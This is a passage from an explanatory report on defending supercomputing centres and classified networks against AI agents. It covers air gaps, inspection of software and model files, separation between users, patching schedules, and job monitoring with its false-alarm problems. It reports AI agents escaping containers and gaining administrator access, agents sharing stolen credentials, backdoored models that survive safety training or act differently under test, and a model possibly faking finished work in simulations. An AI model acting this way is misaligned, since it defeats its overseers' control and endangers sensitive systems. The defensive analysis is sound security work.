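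An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in Finley (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an intruder in, and many turn out to be hard or impossible to exploit. The official did not say that Mythos had failed to break in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and no agency had publicly confirmed Warner's version when International Business Times UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

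Several facts that would settle the matter are not public:

- which systems the testers included, and therefore what "almost all" is a share of
- whether these were live systems or copies
- what access, information and tools Mythos had at the start, and how much people helped it
- whether any supercomputer was among them

Some reports supplied these missing details without enough evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* said the test took place under simulated conditions on 11 June. The Associated Press account supports neither detail, and 11 June was the date of Warner's remarks.

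None of the accounts describes Mythos crossing an air gap. The Next Web notes that the test was authorised and that no outsider broke in. The dispute is therefore about how well classified systems resist a capable model that has permission to attack them. The official's reading is that such a model can find flaws in these systems within hours, while Warner's is that it can also exploit them. Either would be a reason not to rely on the air gap alone, though an outsider can infer little from either about a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

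### What an AI agent loses at the gap, and what it keeps

The air gap is the defence at a supercomputing centre that depends least on the intruder being human. Without a connection, an agent gains nothing from its speed, its patience or running a thousand copies of itself.

Isolation can also cut an AI agent off from the model that directs it, a problem that a human spy does not have. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's commands. The program reports the results and the model chooses the next command, perhaps thousands of times. The most capable models need racks of specialised processors, so the model usually runs in a distant data centre. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude ran on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic could end the operation by closing accounts. If somebody carried only the program into an isolated network, it would have no model to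 choose its commands.

An air gap also cuts the agent off from its operators and from other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared credentials and discoveries on a message board, and people intervened at the important decisions in the 2025 campaign. Neither could happen across an air gap. Nor could an undirected agent get in over the internet, as agents have done at companies when a test environment had an unintended internet connection.

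The case against relying on isolation starts with Stuxnet, which needed no outside link because its makers had planned ahead. AI makes such planning easier. The backers of a directed agent could use AI to write a program that handles many more situations than human programmers would have time to consider. But they would still need to know a lot about the target, because an AI cannot describe a machine it has never seen and classified sites publish little about theirs.

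The problem is more serious when the model itself is inside the air gap. Small models run on a laptop, and a supercomputer has more than enough processors for large ones. An air gap mainly stops an outside agent from directing each step of an intrusion, but a capable model on a classified machine can choose its next step itself. The laboratories have begun installing AI models on classified supercomputers, so nobody would need to smuggle one in. If one of these models exceeded its instructions, the air gap would keep it off the internet but would not limit what it could try on the same network, and perhaps at other sites.

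The government has started to plan for agents that behave this way. In October 2026 the NSA and other agencies issued guidance on "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. Examples include bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data and exploiting flaws to gain access (NSA, 2026). The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It is mainly about testing AI models, but the NSA calls it particularly crucial for defenders of national security systems, among others.

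Isolation also protects secrets better than it protects the accuracy of results. An agent that wanted to steal a warhead design would have to get it out of the building, but an agent could alter a simulation, by accident or to make its own task look finished, without getting anything out. A laboratory that cannot test its weapons relies on those simulations, and a small error in one might go unnoticed for years.

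An air gap is probably still the best single protection against an agent that starts outside the network, and far better than anything an unclassified centre has. It protects less as the software inside becomes more capable. Even after someone has carried an intruder into an isolated network, it will find it hard to work there if the network runs only simple programs, but much easier if the network already holds strong models with permission to run commands.

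### Inspecting software and models on the way in

If the danger comes in with the software, inspection at the border has to improve. Most inspection now checks where a file came from and whether it resembles known malware. A digital signature proves that the file came from the supplier and has not been changed since, but not that the supplier's own systems were clean. In the suspected Russian campaign of 2020, the intruders hid their code in routine updates to Orion, a network management program, and its maker, SolarWinds, unknowingly signed them. A malware scan would not have helped much either, since it looks mainly for known malware.

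A centre can check important programs more thoroughly by building them itself. It brings in the source code, the form that programmers write and read, and compiles it on the classified network. Two teams can compile it separately on different computers. If the build process is exactly repeatable, the results should match to the last bit, and a difference would show that somebody had tampered with one of the builds. This doesn't help if the source code is malicious, so someone still has to read it. A large scientific program may have a million lines, and no centre has the staff to read each new version in full.

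AI could do much of the work of reading updates before anyone installs them. A model that finds flaws in classified systems within hours can also look for hidden functions in an update. Using models from more than one developer would be safer, because a single model could miss certain kinds of hidden function or could itself have been tampered with.

Model files are harder to inspect than programs. Some formats can contain program code that runs when somebody opens the file. A centre can prevent this by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers. But those numbers determine how the model behaves, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Nobody can predict what the model will do by reading them. Researchers have trained models to behave well until they meet a particular cue, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

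A checksum has the same limitation as a signature. The centre can use it to confirm that it received the file the developer released, but not to predict how the file will behave.

The best available check is therefore to watch the model at work before it gets near anything important. A centre could keep a small quarantine system on the classified side, with no link to the main network, and give each new model realistic jobs there with invented data. Staff would plant files that the model had no reason to open and see whether it opened them. They would repeat the tests for every new version, since an update can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not expect. Passing would be encouraging but would not prove much, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a few weeks in quarantine cannot cover everything it will meet in a year of real work. The centre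 should therefore also limit what an approved model can reach.

Outgoing transfers need attention as well, and simple limits on volume can help. Suppose that an intruder wanted to remove one terabyte, roughly the size of a very large AI model. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, this would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the equipment at the border physically could not pass more than one gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days. The limit would do little for a smaller secret. A page of plain text takes about two kilobytes, so half a million pages would fit into a single day's allowance. Only a review of the contents can protect those, and a reviewer can't read half a million pages. The text that people release for others to read could have a far lower limit of its own.

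Inspecting patches takes time, and delay is also dangerous because AI is finding flaws so quickly. On a conventional isolated network, a few weeks of inspection add little risk, because an outsider cannot reach the flaw. Deciding whether to wait is much harder at a centre that runs a capable model inside its network, because the model can reach an unpatched flaw. Such a centre might install the most urgent patches at once and switch off the model's ability to run commands until it has inspected them. This would inconvenience the scientists who use the model, but the centre would not have to choose between a known flaw and an uninspected patch.

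The Committee on National Security Systems would have to make such checks compulsory for national security systems. It does not appear to have published rules specifically for model files. It has an opportunity to write some because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 set tight deadlines for updating policies on these systems, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber briefing June 16 2026* (2026).

### A shared cloud for nuclear weapons data

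The isolated space is getting larger as the threat from inside grows. On 30 June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud environment, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design. A cloud is a pool of computers that many users share over a network, each using as much capacity as they need. According to NNSA (2026), this is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole agency. It will connect laboratories, plants and other sites, and supports engineering design, data analysis, and advanced computing and simulation. It will also hold the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

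In 2019 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was already planning to host classified applications at an East Coast data centre, according to Route Fifty's *Nuclear security agency pushing cloud platforms* (2019). Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering* describes a related project, the NNSA Secret Cloud Network, which will offer email and collaboration tools to everyone on the classified network. Intelligence agencies are also moving to the cloud. Constantin's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI processors to the big developers, plans to run its platform inside the sealed facilities where agencies keep secret intelligence. Its partner Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle accreditation and security.

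A classified cloud can be as isolated from the internet as a single machine in a vault, but it changes how people and sites on the classified side are separated from one another. When each laboratory kept its secrets on its own computers, an intruder at one site had to find a way to the next. In a shared environment, the laboratories use the same tools, and the boundaries between them depend much more on software and how administrators configure it. NNSA says that the cloud maintains the necessary boundaries. These may well be good, but an AI agent can test thousands of settings for a mistake, which would not help it if no cable connected the sites. OpenAI's agents escaped from their separate compartments through one server that all of them could reach.

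Sharing also has security advantages. One expert team can fix a flaw at every site at once and watch activity across all of them. The Energy Department credited a commercial cloud service with limiting the damage from the SharePoint flaws, though that service was unclassified. Engineers who can open a drawing in a shared system also have less reason to carry it between sites on a disc, which matters because the 2008 infection began with portable media.

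The new cloud probably makes little difference to an outside agent as long as the air gap holds, but it could help an agent already inside much more, since a single success might give it access to data from several sites. The cloud also adds a supplier whose updates must be brought in regularly, so inspecting what crosses the gap becomes more important. NNSA has not said publicly whether El Capitan or any other weapons supercomputer connects to the cloud, who administers the cloud from day to day, or how its updates cross the gap. If the supercomputers do connect, it would be sensible to let only jobs and results pass between them and the cloud, and to give the supercomputers separate administrators whose accounts do not work in the cloud.

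## Separation between users inside a shared supercomputer

An intruder with an ordinary account is already past the gateway, whether it used a stolen login or started as an AI assistant on a user's laptop. An AI model that a laboratory has installed on an isolated machine is in much the same position. The damage either could do depends on how well the supercomputer separates its users.

### What an ordinary account can reach

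Almost all supercomputers run Linux, an operating system that records an owner and a group for every file, and who may read, change or run it. When a program tries to open a file, Linux checks whether that record allows the user who started the program to do so. A missile engineer can share a design with a project group of five colleagues, and anyone else who tries to open it gets an error message. Guo and colleagues observe in their 2024 guide that these file permissions and the operating system's limits on what each program may do are often the only boundaries between users.

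This check relies on settings that people can get wrong. A user who can't get a shared script to work may open a whole folder to everyone on the machine and forget to close it. An agent could search a million folders for such mistakes, which few human intruders would have the patience to do.

An administrator can read every file, regardless of its permissions. On an office network, an intruder with administrator rights on one computer may still have to break into the next. A supercomputer's nodes trust each other much more, because they have to work as one machine. Guo and colleagues warn that administrator rights on one compute node may amount to the same rights on all of them, depending on how the centre has set them up. The node that requests a file from storage usually does the permission check too, so the check offers little protection if an intruder controls that node.

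Some traffic between nodes bypasses the operating system. On an ordinary network, a program hands its data to the operating system, which checks it and sends it on. A supercomputer's network hardware can instead copy data straight from one node's memory into another's, which is much faster but skips the operating system's usual protections. Guo and colleagues add that some of this hardware may not have had thorough security testing, and that its speed and complexity make suspicious activity hard to spot.

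Users also run their own code. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes every supercomputer user as a software developer, though few have trained as one. Much of their code is a first draft that nobody has checked for security, and it often relies on other people's code. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining program that needs 150 other pieces of software.

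An intruder's most dangerous step is therefore the one from ordinary user to administrator. The intruders of 2020 gained administrator access at one British centre, and OpenAI's agents gained it on a research cluster in July 2026. Supercomputing centres give accounts to hundreds or thousands of people, so they can't treat a flaw as less urgent because an attacker needs an account to exploit it, as most organisations can.

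### Why speed came first

Delays too short to notice when loading a web page add up on a supercomputer. A simulation may have to exchange data between nodes a million times, with each exchange waiting for the one before, so an extra three milliseconds per exchange would add 50 minutes.

Security patches can reduce performance far more than that. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in the design of most modern processors, and software makers issued patches that worked around them. The team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, found that the patches reduced performance by 15 to 40 per cent. According to Prout and colleagues, some industries refused to accept that loss, and operating systems gained an option to turn the protection off.

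Centres also have a financial reason not to leave a node idle while staff clean or patch it. According to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2024), they commonly keep their machines more than 95 per cent busy to justify the expense.

For the same reason, centres have sometimes avoided defence in depth, which means protecting the same thing in several ways in case one fails. Each layer slows the machine a little, and a second layer seems pointless while the first one works. Prout and colleagues think this has left supercomputers vulnerable to newly discovered kinds of flaw. That risk was tolerable when such discoveries were rare, but AI models are now making them much more common.

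### Making a shared machine feel private

Some protections do not slow the machine down, and Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre has spent more than two decades looking for them. It wants each user to feel alone on the machine. Its staff considered teaching users to write safer code but decided that this was hopeless, partly because new students arrive every autumn, so they changed the system instead.

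Users there cannot see each other's programs or queued jobs. They can share files only through a project group that the centre has approved, and a named person, usually the project leader, decides who belongs to it. The system also stops users from opening a folder to everyone, a mistake that a patient agent could otherwise search for.

The centre also built its own firewall for traffic inside the machine. An ordinary firewall allows or blocks types of traffic, which doesn't help when researchers write new programs every week. This one checks who owns the program at each end and allows a connection only if both belong to the same user, or to a project group that has opted in. It checks each connection only when it opens, so data flows at close to full speed afterwards. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes the overhead as low.

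The change that most affected daily work was giving each user whole nodes. While one user's job is running on a node, the scheduler places only that user's other jobs there. A program that crashes the node then disrupts nobody else's work, and an intruder on the node has no other users' jobs to spy on there.

Allocating whole nodes can waste capacity. If a user opens a small interactive notebook that needs two processor cores on a node with 64, about 97 per cent of the cores sit idle. *LLload* (2024) reports that notebooks and short test jobs at first tied up so many nodes that large jobs could not get enough, and that the centre had to adapt several of its tools. But *Node-Based Job Scheduling for Large Scale Simulations of Short Running Jobs* (Byun, Arcand and colleagues, 2021) found that scheduling by node also made the scheduler up to 100 times faster than other leading systems, because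 it had far fewer pieces to track.

*Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that German centres already routinely allocate whole nodes, even though many jobs do not fill them. As nodes get bigger, more capacity is wasted, and centres will be more tempted to share nodes again.

The best evidence for the Lincoln approach comes from a flaw in a widely used job scheduler that became public in 2020. The centre had already hidden users' programs from each other, and that setting protected it before anyone there knew about the flaw. An extra layer is most valuable when defenders don't yet know about a flaw, and AI is likely to make that situation more common.

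Prout and colleagues describe their own system, and they have not published a test in which a skilled attacker or an AI agent tried to get from one account to another. They accept that a few routes between users remain. They say the measures greatly reduce accidental leaks and confine the effects of misbehaving code to one user's account, which is a more modest claim than saying they would stop a determined intruder.

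A single account may also give access to too much. An engineer who works on an open climate project and an export-controlled engine design can read both sets of files, and so can an AI assistant running under the engineer's account. Separation between users does not stop the assistant from copying files between the two projects. A centre could give the engineer a second account for the controlled work, with its own login. This would be inconvenient for people who work on several projects, but an agent using the climate account would then have no access to the engine design.

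### Separate networks and separate machines

Guo and colleagues recommend several physically separate networks within one supercomputer. Administrators control the nodes over a network reserved for them, while users' jobs exchange data over another. An agent on an ordinary account then has no direct connection to the equipment that can switch nodes off or replace their software. The cost is mostly extra cables and switches, and the calculations do not slow down.

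Encrypting traffic inside the machine would add protection, but Guo and colleagues concede in the draft overlay that this may not be practical yet. They suggest private networks instead.

Separation is harder where a supercomputer doubles as a cloud and many organisations run software on the same hardware. In *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, Friese, Eleliemy and Haus (2025) examined the software for one commercial supercomputer network and judged it unsuitable for such sharing, because its designers had mostly expected one tenant at a time. They added a layer that keeps tenants apart with minimal loss of speed. Their result suggests that separation is sometimes weak because designers did not plan for several tenants, and that better separation need not be slow.

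The strongest option is to give export-controlled work its own machine, as Livermore does with its restricted zones. An intruder on the open machine would find no controlled files there, whatever access rights it gained. A cheaper option is to reserve a partition (a group of nodes) for controlled work, but it may still share storage and administrators with the rest of the machine.

Separate machines are less flexible than a shared one. If the restricted machine is half empty while open users wait in a queue, the centre can't lend them the spare half without weakening the separation. Separate machines also suit a few large categories better than many small ones, since a centre with 500 projects cannot buy 500 supercomputers. Prout and colleagues note that older systems for dividing a machine into security levels never scaled to thousands of users. At least one storage product made for such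 systems is no longer on sale.

### Cleaning nodes, containers and encryption

A job can leave data in a node's memory when it ends, especially on graphics processors, which do not clear their own memory between users. Lincoln Laboratory clears this memory at the end of each job, and the draft overlay calls for the same step on every machine with graphics processors. Sharing one processor between several users at once is riskier. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud companies run AI models, concludes that this sharing severely weakens the isolation between customers, and that hardware which encrypts each customer's memory adds noticeable overhead.

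A more thorough cleaning restarts the whole node from a fresh copy of its software, which should also remove most programs that an intruder has left running. The cost depends on how long jobs last. If a restart takes r minutes and a job takes j minutes, the share of time lost is

r ÷ (r + j).

If a restart takes ten minutes, a centre that restarted nodes after every job would lose about 14 per cent of its capacity if each job took an hour, but 0.1 per cent if each took a week. A centre could therefore restart nodes after long jobs and after any job that handled controlled data, and use a quicker cleaning after the rest.

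The fresh copy has to be trustworthy. Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, on a security standard that lists settings to make their supercomputers' version of Linux harder to attack. On machines whose nodes have no disks, every node loads the same copy at startup, so staff can inspect one copy instead of thousands. Because every node depends on it, that copy also needs better protection than almost anything else at the centre.

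Containers package a program with the other software it needs, and they can restrict which folders and network connections the program may use. But they can hide old or unsafe software from the centre's checks, and programs in containers often run slower than programs built for the machine. All the containers on a node also share one operating system. OpenAI's agents escaped from their containers in July, so a container is better as an extra layer of separation than as the only one.

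Encrypting each user's or project's files with a separate key can protect them even from an administrator who does not have that key. The more common method, which encrypts the whole file system with one key, does not separate users. Separate keys would be a real obstacle to an agent that had gained administrator rights and wanted to copy the archive. They protect less while a job is running, because the node has to decrypt the data to work on it. Guo and colleagues give no figure for how much encryption slows the system and advise centres to measure this themselves.

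### Patches that wait for a scheduled outage

All of these boundaries depend on software, which has flaws that need patches. An office computer can install a patch overnight, but a supercomputing centre usually waits for a planned outage because a restart would kill jobs that have been running for days. Academic centres often announce monthly or quarterly maintenance. NIST's draft overlay lets each organisation choose its own interval. Guo and colleagues warn in the overlay that patches may also have to wait for the manufacturer, and that some jobs run for longer than the time a centre allows itself for patching.

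A flaw that becomes public at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between outages. The number of known but unpatched flaws at any time is the number that appear each year, multiplied by the average wait as a fraction of a year. Suppose that 12 serious flaws a year affect a centre's software, and that AI raises this to 60:

| Time between outages | Average wait | Unpatched flaws at 12 a year | Unpatched flaws at 60 a year |
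|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The rates are invented, but they show why a patching schedule that used to be acceptable may no longer be. A centre with quarterly outages would have to patch every 18 days to keep its risk at the earlier level.

Releasing a patch can also increase the risk to anyone who has not installed it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a warning from Google that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. A centre that waits 45 days to install a patch may therefore give intruders that long to find the flaw this way and exploit it.

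Hurried patching has its own dangers. In November, the NSA's classified internal network went down after the PHP patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find a broad set of PHP flaws, which led to urgent calls for updates. Clayton, the intelligence director, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and Matishak reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening.

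A supercomputing centre has more reason than most to worry about this because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a test system as large as the real one is often impractical. Some faults also take a long time to appear. Microsoft traced its own outage that month partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

### What inspectors found at Energy Department sites

The Energy Department's inspector general audits the department's unclassified computers every year, including those of the weapons laboratories' parent agency. The inspector general's report *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers tests at 29 locations. At nine of them, inspectors found many devices that lacked the latest patches or ran software its maker no longer supported.

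At one location, inspectors found more than 510 flaws from missing updates on 10 of the 15 servers they tested. A year later, they found 660 on 17 of 18 servers. Much of the increase came from testing more servers, as the average rose only from 34 flaws per server to 37. But the location had known about the problem for a year and had not reduced it.

The causes were mostly mundane. Two sites had automatic patching tools that did not work properly. At another, two departments each thought the other was responsible for updates. Sites can fix these problems without AI, and defensive AI would not help much until they do.

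There was little sign of improvement the following year. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier reviews, though the public version does not show how many concerned patching. In May, DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) added that the department had not completed an inventory of its information systems, without which it can't reliably patch them all.

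None of these audits is specifically about supercomputers, and the inspectors do not name the sites. The staff who run a flagship machine may well be more careful than those who look after office computers. But users log in to supercomputers from office computers, so weaknesses in office computers matter too.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, with the added advantages of having the source code, being able to test without hiding, and being able to start before a model is on general sale. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and to the Linux Foundation, which supports much of the world's open-source software, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some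 in every major operating system and web browser. Almost all supercomputers run Linux, so they benefit from repairs to it too.

Anthropic also said at the launch that more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Some delay was inevitable, because software maintainers need time to check each report and write a repair. Still, the figure shows that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

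The government also has these tools. Intelligence agencies have run Mythos on their own classified systems. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian government networks, had received full access about a week earlier, but without clear guidance from the White House. However, no laboratory appears to have published what such a model found in a supercomputer's software or how quickly staff fixed it.

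The defenders' argument is probably right over several years, since a flaw repaired everywhere is gone for good. It is weaker in the meantime, especially for supercomputers compared with most systems. A model can find a flaw in an hour and propose a repair the same day, but the centre may wait weeks to install it.

Centres could shorten that wait without stopping the whole machine. The draft overlay notes that administrators can send updates through the job scheduler, so that each node updates itself when its current job ends. At the Army centre, where standard jobs last up to a week, most of the machine would be up to date within about seven days. Until then, nodes would run different versions, which can disrupt jobs that span many of them. Login nodes are easier to update, because a centre usually has several and can restart them one at a time. They should be updated first, since every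 user, and any agent using a stolen account, arrives there. For the worst flaws, a centre could close the login nodes for a few hours and let queued jobs carry on, as ARCHER did in 2020.

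## Job auditing and network monitoring

A centre can watch for anyone exploiting a known flaw that it has not yet patched. Monitoring also covers cases that login checks and vetting miss, such as an AI assistant acting in an approved user's open session.

### What a centre records

A single job leaves traces in several places. The gateway logs who connected, when, and from which address. The operating system on the login node can record each command. The job scheduler records the project, the number of nodes, the start and end times, and the name the user gave the job. While the job runs, sensors on each node measure processor and memory use, temperature and power. The storage servers measure how much data programs read and write, and can log which files the programs open. Network equipment at the border keeps flow records, which show the two addresses in a connection, how long it lasted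 and how much data passed, but not the contents.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory has released records like these from one of its machines. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes more than two terabytes of processor readings, file activity and scheduler entries, with identifying details removed. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that the collection has over two million workload traces from about nine months, or roughly 7,300 a day.

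Logs get much larger when they cover every program inside a job. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes logging at this level for 12 volunteers on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. Over three months, the volunteers ran 13,448 jobs, which started 2.3 million processes (running programs), or about 170 per job. At that rate, a centre running 20,000 jobs a day would have to log 3.4 million processes daily. Sensor readings are more compact. Nine readings a second from each of 12,000 graphics processors, about as many as LUMI has, produce some 9 billion numbers a day, which would fit on a memory stick.

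Logging takes up storage and can slow the machine, so in the draft overlay Guo and colleagues advise centres to set priorities. The management zone should have the most detailed logs, followed by the access zone, then data storage, and finally the computing zone. They also advise removing duplicates, because a parallel job can log the same event on many nodes. This order makes sense against an intruder who wants administrator rights, but it works less well against an AI agent in an ordinary account. Such an agent might only run jobs and read files, so it would spend most of its time in the two zones with the least logging.

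Support staff and administrators read many of these records to find slow, failing or wasteful jobs. According to Jakobsche and colleagues, the system typically raises an alert when a measurement passes a threshold, and people do any deeper analysis afterwards. The Army centre's cap on processor time on its login nodes is one such threshold.

Load thresholds are an imprecise way to detect misuse of a supercomputer, because legitimate jobs also load it heavily. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a computing cluster shared by many research groups, where criminals had been mining cryptocurrency through services that users had left unsecured. The staff first relied on alerts about overloaded nodes, but legitimate work often triggered them. They switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records which programs start and with which commands, and checks them against rules.

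### Recognising a program by its traces

A job's name is little help in identifying the program it runs, because the user chooses the name. Many unrelated programs are called "a.out", the compiler's default name, and Python programs all appear under the name of the Python interpreter. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise programs in other ways.

In experiments at Berkeley Lab between 2015 and 2017, described in *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from the electric current they draw. One sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack recorded the current 120 times a second while the rack ran 12 benchmark programs that imitate common scientific software, 50 times each. A program that alternates between calculating and waiting makes the current rise and fall in a pattern. Copos and Peisert cut the recordings into two-second windows and trained a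 random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to identify the program.

They scored it with two measures:

precision = correct identifications ÷ all identifications of that program

recall = correct identifications ÷ all actual runs of that program

With one program on the rack, the classifier scored 100 per cent for both precision and recall on three programs. It also found every run of a sorting program, but about five out of six of its identifications of that program were wrong, a precision of 17 per cent. The researchers then added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell, mostly because false identifications increased, although one program that used a lot of power remained recognisable among ten others.

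This method does not slow the machine. The sensor is outside the computers, so an intruder with administrator rights would find its readings harder to edit than a log file.

Tang and colleagues studied readings from graphics processors at Lincoln Laboratory, labelling by hand 3,430 AI training jobs that covered 26 types of neural network. Given one minute of readings from the middle of a job, their best random forest identified the type correctly 93 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 83 per cent with the first minute, possibly because most jobs start by loading data in much the same way.

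*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addresses the simpler problem of detecting whether a graphics processor is training an AI model at all. Rahman and Tajdari want governments to be able to enforce rules on AI development. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. On undisguised work, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the samples that were not training, and did almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Unauthorised training is a plausible reason for an undirected agent to want a supercomputing centre's processors, and the centre could use such a classifier to detect it.

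The program file itself can also identify the software. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one character of the file changes, so it misses new versions. A fuzzy hash takes fingerprints of many pieces of the file, so similar files get similar results, and a computer can score the resemblance from 0 to 100. Two versions of a malaria model scored 79. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, tested the method on 5,333 program files from 92 software packages at the University of Basel. About a third of the test files came from packages the classifier had never seen, which it was supposed to label "unknown". It scored about 90 per cent on the F1 measure, which combines precision P and recall R:

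F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A centre could run this check before a job starts. Jakobsche and colleagues have since tried the fingerprints on LUMI and identified some programs with uninformative names. Only users who opted in took part, but a centre looking for intruders would have to make the recording compulsory. Users may object less to fingerprints than to other monitoring, because staff can compare fingerprints without reading anyone's code.

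These studies show that computers can tell legitimate programs apart, which is easier than spotting an intruder. The Basel data contained no malicious software, and none of the studies tested an AI agent exploring a supercomputer. The methods that use power and processor readings work best on heavy calculations, so they are better at detecting stolen processor time than stolen files.

### Why most alarms would be false

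Even an accurate detector struggles when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a centre runs 20,000 jobs a day and one of them is hostile. Its detector catches 90 per cent of hostile jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

0.9 × 1 = 0.9 real detections

0.01 × 19,999 ≈ 200 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 220 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 33 hours of staff time a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. Staff would probably soon start closing alarms without reading them.

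| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 1 in 670 |
| 1% | 200 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1 in 3 |

The false-alarm rate in the first row is close to the one Rahman and Tajdari measured. In their data, 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct because AI training was common. The same classifier would be nearly useless for finding one forbidden job among 20,000.

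The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Copos and Peisert argue that their approach is less exposed to it than most, because it learns a small set of known programs instead of looking for anything unusual. They cite research showing that 10 to 50 applications account for 60 to 80 per cent of the work at many centres. If the same proportions applied to the number of jobs, 4,000 to 8,000 of the 20,000 would still be running other applications.

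Counting alarms by account helps more. Suppose the 20,000 jobs come from 1,000 users with 20 jobs each, and staff look only at accounts with at least three alarms in a day. A harmless user has about one chance in 1,000 of reaching three, so the staff would see roughly one false case a day instead of 200. An account that ran 20 hostile jobs would almost certainly reach three.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, which is optimistic. A chemist running an unusual program would trigger the detector with every job, so staff would need to record the program as harmless after the first check. The method also does nothing about an intruder that needs only one job.

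### When automated work is normal

Office security tools often look for behaviour that doesn't fit a person at a desk, such as a login at three in the morning, commands entered faster than anyone can type, or one account active in several places at once. Any of these might justify a phone call to the employee.

These signs are much less informative on a supercomputer, because so much legitimate work is automated. Jobs start whenever enough nodes are free, scripts issue commands in bursts, and users often keep several sessions open. The miners at Sarov worked mostly at night, when many legitimate simulations also run.

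Some security products recognise people by their typing rhythm. This could reveal that somebody else had taken over a session, but a user who leaves the typing to a script or an AI assistant has no rhythm to compare.

Auditing also relies on each account belonging to one person, whose past behaviour helps predict what they will do next. An AI assistant working in a user's session mixes its own actions into that history. Several agents might also share one account, as the agents at Hugging Face shared credentials, and the log would show their combined activity as that of one unusually active user.

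The assumption of slow progress affects when staff look at the records. A summary that arrives when a job ends may be a week late, but an agent may need only hours. The classifiers need at most a minute of readings, so the delay comes from waiting for a person to look.

An account's behaviour is a more useful sign of intrusion than evidence that its user isn't human. Jakobsche and Ciorba point out that a user who suddenly runs completely different programs within the same project may have had their login stolen. Refused requests are another good sign. Most users occasionally try to open a file they aren't allowed to read, but an agent searching the whole file system might be refused thousands of times in an hour.

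A centre can also plant decoy files that no project needs. Legitimate users would rarely open one, so an alarm from a decoy would be much more likely to be real than one from a job classifier. Backup software and users' broad searches would set off a few false alarms, which staff would have to learn to recognise.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

In February 2026 someone offered to sell an enormous collection of data, supposedly stolen from a Chinese supercomputing centre over about six months without anyone noticing. If the seller's account is true, the theft is probably the worst known monitoring failure at such a centre.

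The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin opened in 2009 as the first of its kind in China. It serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, according to Yee's April 2026 CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. The centre claims on its website to handle more than 20,000 computing tasks a day, according to Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026), from an aerospace news site.

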